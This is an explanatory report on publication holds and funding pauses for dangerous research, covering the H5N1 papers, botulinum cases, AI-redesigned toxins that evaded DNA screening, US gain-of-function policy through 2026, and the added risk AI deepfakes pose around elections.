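The pause on experiments continued after both papers were published. The researchers extended it for almost eight months beyond the original 60 days, and then three leading flu scientists called for work to resume, saying that the conditions for it "have been met in some countries" and were nearly met in others. In January 2013 the original 39 signatories and one more declared the pause over after a year, about six times as long as they had first announced.

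The researchers first planned to pause for 60 days, but they ended up waiting for governments to write safety rules. Sixty days was enough time for a meeting in Geneva but not for writing the rules, and the signatories could not control how fast governments worked. They chose to end the pause before every country had its rules in place. Other H5N1 research could continue throughout, so the longer pause disrupted less work.

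### Should the journals have published?

Lewis and colleagues wrote in 2018 that the arguments for and against publication remained largely unresolved. Neither the board nor the Geneva group estimated the probability of an attack or the number of lives better surveillance might save. The Geneva group also noted that the experiments could not show how likely the virus was to undergo the same changes in nature.

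The case for publishing rests on the threat of a natural pandemic. H5N1 was already circulating in birds, and every mutation in Fouchier's virus had been found in some natural strain, though never all in the same one. A laboratory that knows which mutations matter can raise the alarm when it finds several of them together. If a pandemic strain was going to emerge anyway, secrecy would have left health agencies less prepared for it.

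Opponents of publication argued that if a virus with anything like H5N1's fatality rate spread as easily as ordinary flu, it could kill more people than any epidemic in living memory. Even a small chance of helping someone build such a virus was therefore a strong reason not to publish. They added that the papers would make this significantly easier for a malicious person, and some thought the teams should never have done the experiments.

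As with substitutes for an AI tool, the effect of redacting a paper depends largely on who might misuse it. The claim that experts could fill in the gaps is a good argument when the concern is a state weapons program, but a weaker one when it is a small group with modest training, for whom the missing pages might have been a real obstacle. Lewis and colleagues argue that openly discussing easily discovered hazards does little harm when the likely misusers are few and sophisticated, but can be risky when they are many and unskilled.

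Building a flu virus takes far more skill than using an image generator, so H5N1 fits the first description better than most AI tools do. That favored publication, but the board's minority had a reasonable case for waiting longer, because the majority's reassurance depended on its interpretation of one disputed result. If that interpretation was wrong, the details could not be made secret again once published.

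### A month's delay over poisoned milk

The US health department had tried to stop a paper once before, in 2005. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu of Stanford University had modeled what would happen if terrorists put botulinum toxin, a potent nerve poison, into the milk supply. After the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* accepted the paper, Stewart Simonson, an assistant secretary at the department, called it a "road map for terrorists" and asked the journal to withhold it.

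CBS News' *Poisoned Milk Report Concerns Feds* gives the planned publication date as 30 May, while Check's *Bioterror paper gets online* (2005) gives it as 25 May. PNAS published the paper on 28 June, four or five weeks late. McCook's *PNAS publishes bioterror paper, after all* reported that the text appeared "as originally accepted".

During the delay, the journal's editors and National Academy of Sciences officials met with government officials to hear their objections. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, learned in these meetings that improvements to pasteurization since 2001 might have made the country safer than the paper estimated. He concluded that anything in the paper important to a terrorist was already on the web. He also thought publicity might lead more companies to follow the government's food-protection guidelines, many of which were voluntary.

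The department never agreed. Its spokesman pointed out that if the Academy was wrong, the department would have to deal with the consequences. That is a fair complaint about letting a journal decide, but the department had been slow to act. Wein had discussed the work with officials the previous autumn and sent the paper to one of them, who did not reply.

This hold ended when the journal had considered the objections, not on a set date or after a fix. The delay lasted about a month and did little harm. The journal's decision also depended on whether the same information was already public, which is easier to check than most such judgments.

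### A gene withheld for want of a treatment

In 2013 researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralize in their tests. They asked to publish without placing the toxin's gene sequence in a public database, because someone might use it to make the toxin. The *Journal of Infectious Diseases* agreed because nobody had yet developed an antitoxin against it. *Rapid Proliferation of Pandemic Research* (Musunuri, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2021) reports that the editors and researchers had first consulted several US government agencies.

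The condition of withholding the sequence until a treatment exists slowed progress toward that treatment, although it looks well designed. Lewis and colleagues point out that the researchers who might have developed the treatment needed the sequence.

The reason for secrecy also turned out to be doubtful. Other laboratories tested samples of the bacterium, and their results contradicted the original findings on how different the gene was and whether existing antitoxins worked. If the later results were right, a treatment had existed all along, and secrecy had made that harder to discover.

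Withholding the sequence also gave the discoverers an advantage over other scientists in the field. In a commentary on the later tests, Keim wrote that it is "unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives". A hold can impede competitors even when the motives are good, so someone other than the discoverers should be able to examine the evidence for the hold.

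Lewis and colleagues lean toward at least limited disclosure in this case because faster work on a treatment was worth some risk. The toxin does not spread from person to person, and even state weapons programs have struggled to distribute such poisons widely, so the worst outcome was a terrorist attack rather than a global catastrophe.

### Waiting for a patch

The most successful hold on publication involved AI. Companies that make DNA to order screen their orders for sequences resembling those of known toxins and pathogens. In late 2023 Microsoft researchers found that AI protein-design tools could redesign dangerous proteins, such as the poison ricin, so that the screening software failed to recognize them. The researchers worked only on computers and did not test whether the redesigned proteins were still poisonous.

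In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, describes how the team borrowed the computer security practice of keeping a flaw secret until there is a fix. They worked privately with DNA companies, biosecurity organizations and policymakers for ten months, testing the screening systems and developing patches. They disclosed the problem only after companies had widely adopted the patches.

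Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues first reported the findings in a December 2024 preprint, *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, about a year after the project began. *Science* published the peer-reviewed paper on 2 October 2025.

Even then the team withheld the sensitive data and code. A nonprofit called the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) holds this material, sorted into tiers by how much harm it could do. Researchers who want access must say who they are, where they work and what they plan to do, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Approved researchers sign agreements that include confidentiality terms. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another organization will take over if IBBIS can no longer do the job.

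This is close to what the American board wanted for the H5N1 papers in 2012, when its members agreed that a secure way to share sensitive findings was essential. The Geneva group had asked who would qualify for access, who would decide and how the material would stay confidential. Thirteen years later the Microsoft team answered each of these questions for one paper and provided an endowment to keep the system running permanently. Horvitz believes that *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for hazardous information.

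The team also had an easier problem than protecting the world's population against H5N1, which nobody could have done in ten months. In the team's case, a software patch could reduce the danger, and a fairly small industry could install it. An international consortium of more than 40 DNA companies already existed to coordinate such work.

The account of this arrangement's success comes mainly from people who took part. Screening is voluntary under the guidance most companies follow, so an attacker may find a supplier that does not screen. Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory told the National Academies workshop in 2025 that tiered access is hard to enforce, because once anyone has the material "it's out of your control". Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative warned the same workshop that academics and small startups cannot afford to build tiered-access systems.

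Confidential review can also remove too much. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, a DNA company that worked with Microsoft, said that reviewers of an early report on the project disagreed widely about what was dangerous. Drafting tended to continue until everyone was satisfied, so the most cautious reviewers had the most influence over what was cut, according to the National Academies record of the workshop. Diggans wanted agreed categories of hazard so that reviewers would have to justify a cut, not just ask for it.

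### The holds side by side

The table includes the pause on H5N1 experiments, although it was not a publication hold, because it ran alongside one.

| Case | Trigger | Length | End condition | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H5N1 papers, 2011–2012 | Board feared that others would repeat the experiments | About 4½ and 6 months from the board's advice | None set; officials hoped to share the details securely | No sharing system; journals published both papers in full after revisions |
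| H5N1 experiments, 2012–2013 | Public dispute over the papers | 1 year, against a planned 60 days | First a date, then safety conditions for the work | Researchers resumed when some countries had met the conditions |
| Milk paper, 2005 | Health department's objection | 4 to 5 weeks | Journal's review of the objection | Journal published without substantive changes |
| Botulinum gene, 2013 | No known antitoxin | Open-ended | A treatment | Fewer laboratories could work on one; later tests contradicted the premise |
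| AI-designed proteins, 2023–2025 | Screening software missed altered toxins | About 1 year to the preprint, 2 to the journal | Companies' adoption of patches | Team published, with sensitive data under tiered access |

The usefulness of a hold did not depend on its length alone. The longest delay before publication led to a repair, and the shortest at least gave the editors time to check an objection. The botulinum hold had a clear condition for publication, but it kept essential information from the people who could have met that condition. The Microsoft team gave the DNA companies the information they needed from the start and withheld it from everyone else.

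These five cases are a small sample, and they include only holds that became public. Some of the most effective holds may have left no record. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got an alarming result, destroyed their virus stocks and never published.

### Why publication is a late place to stop

Journals have rarely withheld a finished paper permanently. Musunuri and colleagues list disputes over the reconstructed 1918 flu virus, H5N1, another bird flu strain and a synthetic horsepox virus, and in each case the editors or their advisers eventually chose to publish. The exceptions they found were the botulinum papers and some manuscripts on smallpox and anthrax that another journal rejected for security reasons. After the H5N1 dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to review worrying papers. By 2025 it had asked some authors for changes but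 rejected nothing on safety or security grounds.

This could mean that few papers are dangerous enough to reject, or that reviewers find it hard to say no once the work exists. Michael Imperiale, who served on the biosecurity board during the H5N1 dispute, told the 2025 workshop that the publication stage is "way too late" to stop anything. He said that most reviewers do not know what to look for and that authors who meet resistance at one journal can try another.

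Authors can also bypass journals. Musunuri and colleagues warn that scientists increasingly post preprints before any journal has reviewed them, as many did during the COVID-19 pandemic. The large biology preprint servers screen submissions for dangerous material, but less strictly than journals do. Some developers of biological AI tools post their models and results on their own websites.

The board had reached a similar conclusion in March 2012. When it voted to release the two papers, it also urged the government to identify dangerous research before anyone had a manuscript ready. Government funders can do that because they see proposals before experiments begin. In 2014, the United States paused funding for some of this research.

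## What did the US funding pauses on gain-of-function research achieve?

The October 2014 pause followed several accidents at US government laboratories. That June, dozens of people at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have come into contact with anthrax after staff failed to follow safety procedures. On 1 July, six vials of smallpox virus turned up in an unsecured storage room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). News then broke that the CDC had accidentally shipped a dangerous flu virus to another government laboratory.

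The New Atlantis' *How Virologists Lost the Gain-of-Function Debate* points out that none of these incidents involved genetically altered viruses. Critics of gain-of-function research cited them anyway, because the incidents showed that staff at respected laboratories make careless mistakes. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard, had co-written a paper that year using records of how often laboratory workers catch the pathogens they study. He and his co-author argued that each experiment with an enhanced virus carried a small chance of starting a chain of infections, and perhaps a pandemic. Some prominent virologists replied that the two had misread the data and overstated the danger.

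In July, Lipsitch helped organize a meeting of about 20 people in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* reports that some of them wanted a moratorium and others thought that went too far, so they settled on a statement calling for a careful assessment of risks and benefits. Hundreds of scientists signed it, and hundreds also signed a rival statement expressing confidence in existing safety standards.

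### What the government stopped paying for

On 17 October 2014, the White House paused new federal funding for projects that officials could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. Scientists could still study natural strains, and the head of a funding agency could exempt a project that was urgently needed for public health or national security.

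The U.S. Government (2014) said it would end the pause when it adopted a new policy on this research. The NSABB, the advisory board that had handled the H5N1 papers, would draft recommendations, and a National Academies conference would discuss them. Officials expected to finish within a year but took just over three.

The pause was weaker for work already under way. According to ASPR, the health department's preparedness office, the government stopped projects it funded by contract but only asked scientists with existing grants to pause. It also asked privately funded scientists to pause.

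Five weeks later, officials were still working out which projects the pause covered. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2014) record an official from NIH's infectious disease institute estimating that it covered about 18. He said the pause applied to every influenza virus, including seasonal flu, but was not meant to stop surveillance or routine testing of natural samples. His institute had to send a second letter clarifying this to all the researchers it had told to pause.

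Agencies also decided for themselves whether the pause covered their own research. An internal CDC board decided that it covered none of the CDC's projects. Lipsitch, who had joined the call as a member of the public, questioned that decision. The Department of Agriculture excluded its bird flu research because it used poultry, while the pause concerned mammals. These judgments may all have been correct, but the agencies had an interest in the outcome.

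The pause eventually covered 21 projects. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that NIH later exempted 10 of them, according to NIH director Francis Collins. The early exemptions included work to develop laboratory animals that could catch MERS or SARS. No small animal catches the natural form of MERS, so researchers who want to test a drug on animals first have to adapt the virus to them. Adapting the virus counts as gain-of-function research, but stopping that work would have delayed treatments for a disease then causing outbreaks in the Middle East.

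The other 11 projects stayed on hold until the pause ended. According to Newser's *The Moratorium Was 'Unprecedented.' Now It's Over*, Collins said they were "probably obsolete" by then, and researchers who still wanted to do the work would probably have to apply again. The wait had probably ended these projects without anyone deciding they were too dangerous.

### A risk assessment that settled little

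During the pause, the government commissioned an assessment of the risks and benefits. According to Discover, the assessment concluded that some projects were clearly necessary and others too dangerous, but that most fell in between and would require difficult decisions. This finding was reasonable but gave officials no general rule for deciding which research to fund.

The two sides disagreed about whether anyone could usefully calculate the risks. At a National Academies workshop in 2015, Ron Fouchier, who had made one of the disputed H5N1 viruses, responded to Lipsitch's estimates by saying, "I prefer no numbers rather than ridiculous numbers that make no sense." Other defenders of the research wanted to count its contribution to basic knowledge as a benefit, though they admitted that this was almost impossible to measure.

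The NSABB had split in 2012 over how well laboratory mutations predict what happens in nature, and that argument continued. Lipsitch pointed to a drug-resistant flu virus that had spread around the world a few years earlier. Virologists had already studied one of its mutations in the laboratory, where it severely weakened a common flu strain. As that strain evolved in the wild, the same mutation became an advantage, so anyone relying on the laboratory result would have dismissed the mutation as harmless.

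Lipsitch and two colleagues compared the experiments to medical trials, which researchers may run only if they cannot get the results more safely. People can refuse to take part in a trial, but an escaped virus could infect anyone. Critics also suggested safer methods, such as working with weakened viruses or isolated parts of a virus. Defenders doubted that these methods could answer the same questions.

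### Case-by-case review under P3CO

The pause ended on 19 December 2017, when the health department issued a framework called Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight, or P3CO. Under P3CO, a funding agency such as NIH first decided whether a project was likely to create or use a pathogen made more transmissible or more virulent in humans. If so, the agency sent the proposal to a health department committee, which considered whether the science was sound, whether the benefits justified the risks, and whether a safer method would work equally well. The agency then made the final funding decision.

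Collins said the new process was a way of "regularizing" decisions that NIH had already been making through exemptions. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, objected that the framework did not explicitly require the benefits to outweigh the risks. Lipsitch called it a small step forward but saw a loophole in the test of whether a safer method could answer the same question. Some questions, such as whether a natural strain could evolve to become highly contagious, can be answered only by a dangerous experiment, so the most dangerous projects could easily pass it.

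The committee reviewed very few projects, only three by The New Atlantis's count. Two had begun before the pause, and the committee let them resume. It approved the third with changes, but the money went to alternative methods instead. The New Atlantis found no outright rejections, but Undark describes one from July 2024, based on an anonymous scientist's account.

That scientist's team had found a part of the COVID-19 virus that tended to mutate as the virus spread among people. They added some of these natural mutations to a weakened version of the original virus. The modified virus grew better than the weakened version and made animals sicker, but it grew less well than the original. In February 2022 the team asked NIH for money to find out why. Expert reviewers thought the project was worth funding, but NIH sent it for P3CO review over the team's objections.

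The team spent hundreds of hours on paperwork without a template and submitted the full application in January 2024. The committee rejected it six months later, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful. Delay had again helped end a project, and this time the reviewers' own process had caused much of the delay. Michael Imperiale, a virologist who had served on the NSABB, said he would need more information to judge whether the work was dangerous, but that the review had clearly taken too long.

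The committee may have reviewed few projects because few dangerous ones existed. Imperiale estimates that only about a dozen laboratories worldwide, including a handful in the United States, do the riskiest work. The committee also saw only the projects NIH chose to send, and NIH may have sent too few. The health department asked the NSABB to review the framework in January 2020, but the pandemic delayed the work and the board did not publish its recommendations until March 2023. A May 2024 policy based on them widened the range of experiments that needed outside review.

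### The coronavirus research that continued

A study of bat coronaviruses did more than any other project to discredit the pause. EcoHealth Alliance, a US nonprofit, had an NIH grant for the study and passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. The work continued throughout the pause and never went to the P3CO committee.

NIH had decided the experiments did not meet its definition of gain-of-function research. Ralph Baric, a virologist involved in the project, suggested this was because the virus could already attach to human cells, unlike the H5N1 viruses that had prompted the debate. But some of the hybrid viruses made in Wuhan later proved more infectious and more harmful in mice carrying human genes, according to U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*. Critics therefore dispute NIH's original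 decision.

Nobody has established where COVID-19 came from. Most scientists think it passed naturally from animals to people, while several US agencies, including the CIA, favor a laboratory origin with low or moderate confidence. Whichever is right, the Wuhan project exposed a weakness in the pause. Officials had to predict an experiment's result before deciding whether to stop it, but scientists often run experiments because they cannot predict the result. In the early 2000s, for example, two Australian researchers accidentally made a deadlier strain of mousepox while trying to turn the virus into a contraceptive for mice.

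### A new order and a missed deadline

The May 2024 policy combined the rules for gain-of-function research with those for other dual-use research. Universities spent a year preparing for it to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy to revise or replace the policy within 120 days.

The order suspended federal funding until the new policy was ready and called for a strategy on research done without federal money, which earlier policies had not covered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025).

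The new policy is dated 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the deadline of 2 September 2025. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who reviewed drafts for NIH until August 2025, said there was no practical reason for missing the deadline. The arguments he heard were about how much the public would see and whether agencies could bypass the rules on national security grounds, according to *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* (Britschgi, 2025). Nickels favors strict rules, and his account covers only part of the delay.

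The missed deadline did more damage than a late policy normally would, because the suspension was already in force. Researchers whose projects NIH had stopped could not apply for review under the new rules until the rules were written.

### Why so many of the suspended projects were about tuberculosis

In July 2025, NIH suspended more than 40 research awards. Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV, counted at least 22 among them that concerned tuberculosis, a bacterial disease that kills more than a million people a year. The 2014 pause had not covered tuberculosis.

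The executive order's definition includes experiments that make a pathogen resistant to treatment, and NIH flagged 12 of the tuberculosis awards for that reason. Most of the suspended studies used common techniques to find the genes that help the bacterium resist antibiotics, survive treatment or evade the immune system. Doctors already face drug-resistant tuberculosis, and these researchers wanted to understand it. A few of the researchers were trying to weaken the bacterium.

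Treatment Action Group wants the funding restored, so its description of the research is not neutral. But the dispute over how NIH made the list suggests that at least some of the projects posed little danger. Scientists at NIH's infectious disease institute had judged nearly a dozen of the tuberculosis studies safe, but Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, added them anyway. NIH defended this in a statement reposted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, saying that staff were supposed to list every project that might meet the definition and had "inappropriately" removed those they considered safe.

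NIH was therefore using the pause to stop any work that might be dangerous and review it later. That can be sensible if the review takes a few weeks, but it becomes a serious burden if the review depends on a policy that is ten months late. In a letter to the White House, Memoli identified another 172 awards that NIH might suspend.

Supporters of tighter rules also complained about the list, because it included low-risk work on bacteria and fungi but almost no research on viruses. Ebright claimed that dozens of projects on SARS, MERS and bird flu met the new definition, and accused NIH's virology staff of deliberately not reporting them. He offered no direct evidence of their motives in Britschgi's article, but it is odd that the list had so little virus research when fear of engineered viruses had inspired the order.

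The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2025) wrote to NIH on behalf of 40 organizations that the suspensions were slowing work on treatments and diagnostic tests. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated 28 July, extends the pause on all research flagged in 2025 until NIH has its own rules for applying the new policy and a review body exists. The rules were due in mid-November 2026. Universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up the committees that must examine new proposals of this kind first.

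### What the July 2026 policy bans

The policy bans federal funding for research that could cause serious harm to society and that aims at, achieves or carries a "substantial risk" of at least one of seven outcomes. These include making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

The ban covers much more than the 2014 pause did:

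| | 2014 pause | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Organisms | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Any harmful microbe or biological toxin |
| Outcomes | More severe disease or easier spread in mammals through the air | Any of seven, including drug resistance |
| Funding | New federal money; voluntary for existing grants | All federal money |
| Exceptions | Urgent public health or security needs | Development of essential medical products and countermeasures |
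| End | Adoption of a new policy | None; officials review the policy at least every four years |

The government may still fund a separate category of research that "could potentially" produce one of the seven outcomes. The scientist and a university committee must first assess the risks and plan how to keep the work from becoming dangerous. A single government-wide review body then makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days. The suspended tuberculosis projects could restart this way if reviewers decide they are not actually dangerous.

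The new system corrects two faults of the earlier one. NIH no longer decides alone which projects need outside review, because agencies must send scientists' declarations about their work to the new body, which can audit up to a quarter of those declaring a project harmless. The 90-day target would also have spared the COVID-19 team most of its wait. The body is less independent than some critics wanted, since the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials. Creating a body fully outside those agencies would take an act of Congress.

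NIH director Jay Bhattacharya called the policy a "paradigm shift" in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). He had argued when Trump signed the order that such research protects no one from pandemics and might cause one. The American Society for Microbiology replied that the restricted categories were so broad that stopping the work would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP (*Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*) that the government should instead spend money on safer facilities and training, though he welcomed the attempt to hold other countries to US standards.

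Lipsitch, who had campaigned for tighter controls for more than a decade, was unsure what the policy would do. He said in SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) that its possible effects "range from too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thought the government meant to "put a chill on" infectious disease research in general.

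### The cost of a broad definition

The text of the U.S. Government policy supports Lipsitch's complaint. The government bans a project that poses a "substantial risk" of a bad outcome, but only reviews one that could "potentially" lead to it. The policy explains "potentially" as a "non-trivial likelihood" in the eyes of relevant experts but gives no threshold for a substantial risk, so two careful reviewers could easily put the same experiment in different categories.

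Some of the outcomes also don't specify a direction. One is "altering the host range" of a pathogen, meaning the species it can infect. Read literally, that includes an experiment that reduces the number of species a virus can infect. The requirement of serious harm to society should exclude such work, but a scientist has to be confident that reviewers will agree.

The penalties give scientists a reason to be cautious. If they fail to recognize and report dangerous research, they and their universities can lose federal funding for up to five years. Nobody faces a comparable penalty for flagging a harmless project or for dropping one to avoid the paperwork. The review body will see the harmless projects that scientists flag, but not those they never propose.

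Scientists made similar choices after 2014. Seema Lakdawala, a flu researcher, reduced her work with dangerous pathogens when she started her own laboratory in 2015. Two years later she received a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses, and university safety officers brought the police to confiscate them. She hired a lawyer, and she says the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous. The university says it followed proper procedures. Lakdawala told Undark that researchers in her field now avoid experiments that may matter greatly for public health.

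A narrow definition can miss risky work, as the Wuhan research showed. An AI company holding back features before an election must also decide how broadly to define what it delays. If it delays only tools that clone candidates' voices, people can still misuse tools that clone other voices, such as those of election officials. Delaying anything that might affect an election would also hold back translation and writing tools that many people use for good purposes. The company can review doubtful cases quickly, however, if it assigns someone to do so before the delay begins.

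### Research on private and foreign money

Lipsitch argued in 2017 that the government should extend the 2014 pause to privately funded experiments, but P3CO, like the pause, concerned federal funding decisions. Separate US rules on possessing and transferring pathogens apply regardless of who funds the work, but they cover only certain dangerous pathogens.

The 2026 policy goes a little further. Universities that receive federal money for the life sciences must report their privately funded work of this kind every year. The government only encourages other institutions to adopt similar checks, but refusing could affect their chances of federal funding later. Officials acknowledge in a footnote that a complete ban would need a new law.

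This gap may matter less within the United States than it appears. NIH has historically funded the handful of US laboratories that do the riskiest work, so withdrawing its money probably stops much of that work. Withdrawing US funding can also stop work abroad. Fouchier's laboratory is in the Netherlands, but the 2014 pause held up his proposals for research on two types of bird flu, and he said in 2017 that he hoped to resubmit them.

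Other countries can still pay for gain-of-function research during a US pause, and the number of paused US grants doesn't measure how much of the research they took over. If a project moves to a country with weaker safety standards, the pause may increase the risk of an accident.

### Did the pauses make anyone safer?

The 2014 pause withheld federal funding from 11 projects for up to three years. How much risk this removed depends on how dangerous the experiments were, which the two sides could not agree on.

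Whether the pause was worthwhile depends heavily on how risky the research was, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose that all 11 projects would otherwise have run for the whole pause, for a total of about 35 project-years. If each project had a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of starting a pandemic that killed a million people, the pause reduced the chance of such a pandemic by about 0.35 percentage points. That is equivalent to saving 3,500 lives on average, which would justify losing a great deal of research. If the chance was 1 in 10 million, the pause saved the equivalent of three or four lives, and the lost research could easily have been worth more.

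We cannot tell from the record which estimate is closer to the truth. Under both, the most likely outcome is that none of these projects causes a pandemic, with or without the pause. If other laboratories took over half the work, the pause's benefit would be halved if they were equally careful, and would disappear if they were twice as likely to have an accident.

The pauses' harm to research is easier to identify than their benefits, but almost as hard to total. Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had to pause all his laboratory work on seasonal flu, although he was not proposing to create a new virus. Christopher Brooke of the University of Illinois waited a few months for a grant to study a flu strain he considered low-risk. Anice Lowen of Emory University worries about students who begin a project and find two or three years later that the rules or the political mood have changed.

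These recollections come from people who mostly opposed the restrictions, and they do not isolate the effect of the pause. The White House also told agencies to tighten laboratory safety in 2014, which probably explains some of what researchers remember, including the month that Lakdawala and her colleagues spent checking freezers for misplaced samples. Measuring the loss would require comparing the paused laboratories with similar ones that kept their funding. Even that comparison might not reveal much, because the pause covered only 21 projects and 10 of them were later exempted.

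The 2014 pause led to a formal review process and gave officials time to create it. They could have created it without stopping the research. The pause gave them more reason to hurry, although they still worked fairly slowly.

Unlike a delay around an election, neither pause was meant to avoid a particularly dangerous period. An engineered flu virus that escaped in 2018 would have been about as harmful as one that escaped in 2014, so waiting could reduce later risk only if someone used the time to make the experiments safer or to decide which ones not to do.

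## How much extra risk does an election bring?

The voice-cloning example assumed that misuse does five times as much harm around an election as in an ordinary week. Nobody seems to have measured that ratio for a real election. Researchers have measured how quickly the effects of political messages fade, how well chatbots persuade people and how much campaigns spend on AI-made ads. These findings at least narrow down where the extra risk could come from.

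### Why the same fake could do more harm near a vote

Voters who act on a fake usually have to wait years for another chance to vote, whereas customers who avoid a shop because of a false rumor can come back the next month. Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election in December 2024 over suspected manipulation on social media, but courts very rarely do this.

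Political messages also wear off. In 2006 the campaign of Rick Perry, then governor of Texas, let Alan Gerber and three other political scientists randomly choose when its television ads would start in each part of the state and how many would run. The researchers polled about 1,000 voters a day. The ads clearly helped Perry at first, but most of the effect disappeared within about a week. If fakes fade as quickly, one seen in early September will move hardly any votes in November, while the same fake in the last few days could move many. This is probably the best evidence that the risk rises steeply just before an election, although it comes from ordinary ads.

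Time for corrections matters too, but perhaps less than people assume. A fact-checker has to find where a recording came from, contact the people in it, and then reach the voters who heard it, which is hard to do in two days. But the philosopher Cailin O'Connor says in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026) that people may keep their bad feelings about a public figure even when they know the video is synthetic. To the extent that this is true, a fake that journalists expose in September still does some harm, so the difference in harm between a September fake and a November one is smaller.

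Election officials are also busiest just before a vote. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) summarizes survey results in which officials worried mainly about inaccurate AI answers and losing the public's trust. Many lack the staff and skills to deal with AI-generated content, and they have little contact with the companies whose tools produce it. A county office will find it much harder to respond to a fake memo about voter eligibility while it is also running polling stations.

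Some of the extra risk involves no misuse. Kevin Greene of Princeton University tested what chatbots and Google's AI summaries told people about when, where and how to vote. Accuracy was mostly about 92 to 95 percent, and it was lower in Spanish. A wrong answer about a registration deadline can keep someone from voting if they get it in October before an election, but it does no harm in a year without one.

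### Why the peak may be low

Most voters have chosen a side by the last weeks of a campaign. In 2018, Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on American campaigns and estimated that contact and advertising had, on average, no effect on which candidate people chose in a general election. Contacting voters months earlier sometimes changed their minds, but the change wore off before they voted. Hardly anyone is therefore open to a message in the weeks when it would still be fresh on election day, so even a fivefold peak in its effect would be small.

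That finding is less reassuring about fakes that aren't meant to change anyone's preference. A voter who has supported one party for 30 years can still believe a call saying the polling station has moved. Voters in primaries and local referendums also tend to know less about their choices and are easier to persuade.

Early voting makes the risky period start earlier, and it makes the last two days matter less than they do in a country where everyone votes on the same day. More than half of American voters in 2024 cast their ballots before election day, so a fake that appeared two days before the election would have come too late to affect most of them.

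The other common objection is that distributing a fake is harder than making one, because reaching people takes followers, advertising money or a gullible editor. This is mostly right, although AI can help with distribution too. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes an Iranian operation, detected by OpenAI, in which operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write their articles. They tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets around the world, and some outlets published them. The convincing writing gave the operatives access to the outlets' audiences, so they didn't need their own. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook engineer, says in Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) that people who can produce endless slightly different versions of a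 post will eventually get some of them past a platform's moderators.

### The fakes of 2023 and 2024

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election on 30 September 2023, an audio recording spread on social media. In it, Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Šimečka and the journalist both said it was fake. The recording appeared during a legally required campaign silence, which made it harder for politicians and news organizations to respond. Šimečka's party lost to Robert Fico's Smer by about five percentage points.

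There is no good evidence that a deepfake (a realistic AI-made imitation of a real person) swung this election, although many articles afterwards treated it as the first such case. Nobody surveyed voters before and after they heard the recording, and Slovaks' trust in their institutions was already low, so the recording may have persuaded mainly people who were never going to vote for Šimečka.

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, commissioned the call and later said he wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. The magician who made the recording told NBC News that it took less than 20 minutes and cost a dollar. Biden won easily, even though supporters had to write in his name.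 The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of state criminal charges.

Both fakes appeared two days before a vote. Whoever timed them evidently thought the last days were the best time to release them, which is weak evidence that they were right.

In December 2024 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, reviewed 78 election deepfakes that the magazine *Wired* had collected from around the world. Half of them, 39, were not meant to deceive. In Indonesia that year, for example, the party Golkar published a video of the dictator Suharto endorsing its candidates (NPR, 2024). He had died in 2008, so few viewers can have thought the recording was real. For the deceptive cases, Kapoor and Narayanan estimated what the same fake would have cost without AI, for instance by hiring an actor or a photo editor, and found that the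 cost was usually modest. They concluded that misinformation spreads mainly because people want to believe it, and that making it cheaper to produce changes little.

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute similarly found almost no evidence that AI had affected the results of European elections that year, according to VICE (2024). Both reviews could include only fakes that somebody had noticed, so they would probably have missed a cloned voice in a private phone call or a closed chat group. They also cover the tools of 2024, and image and video generators have become much better and cheaper since.

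### Chatbots that argue with voters

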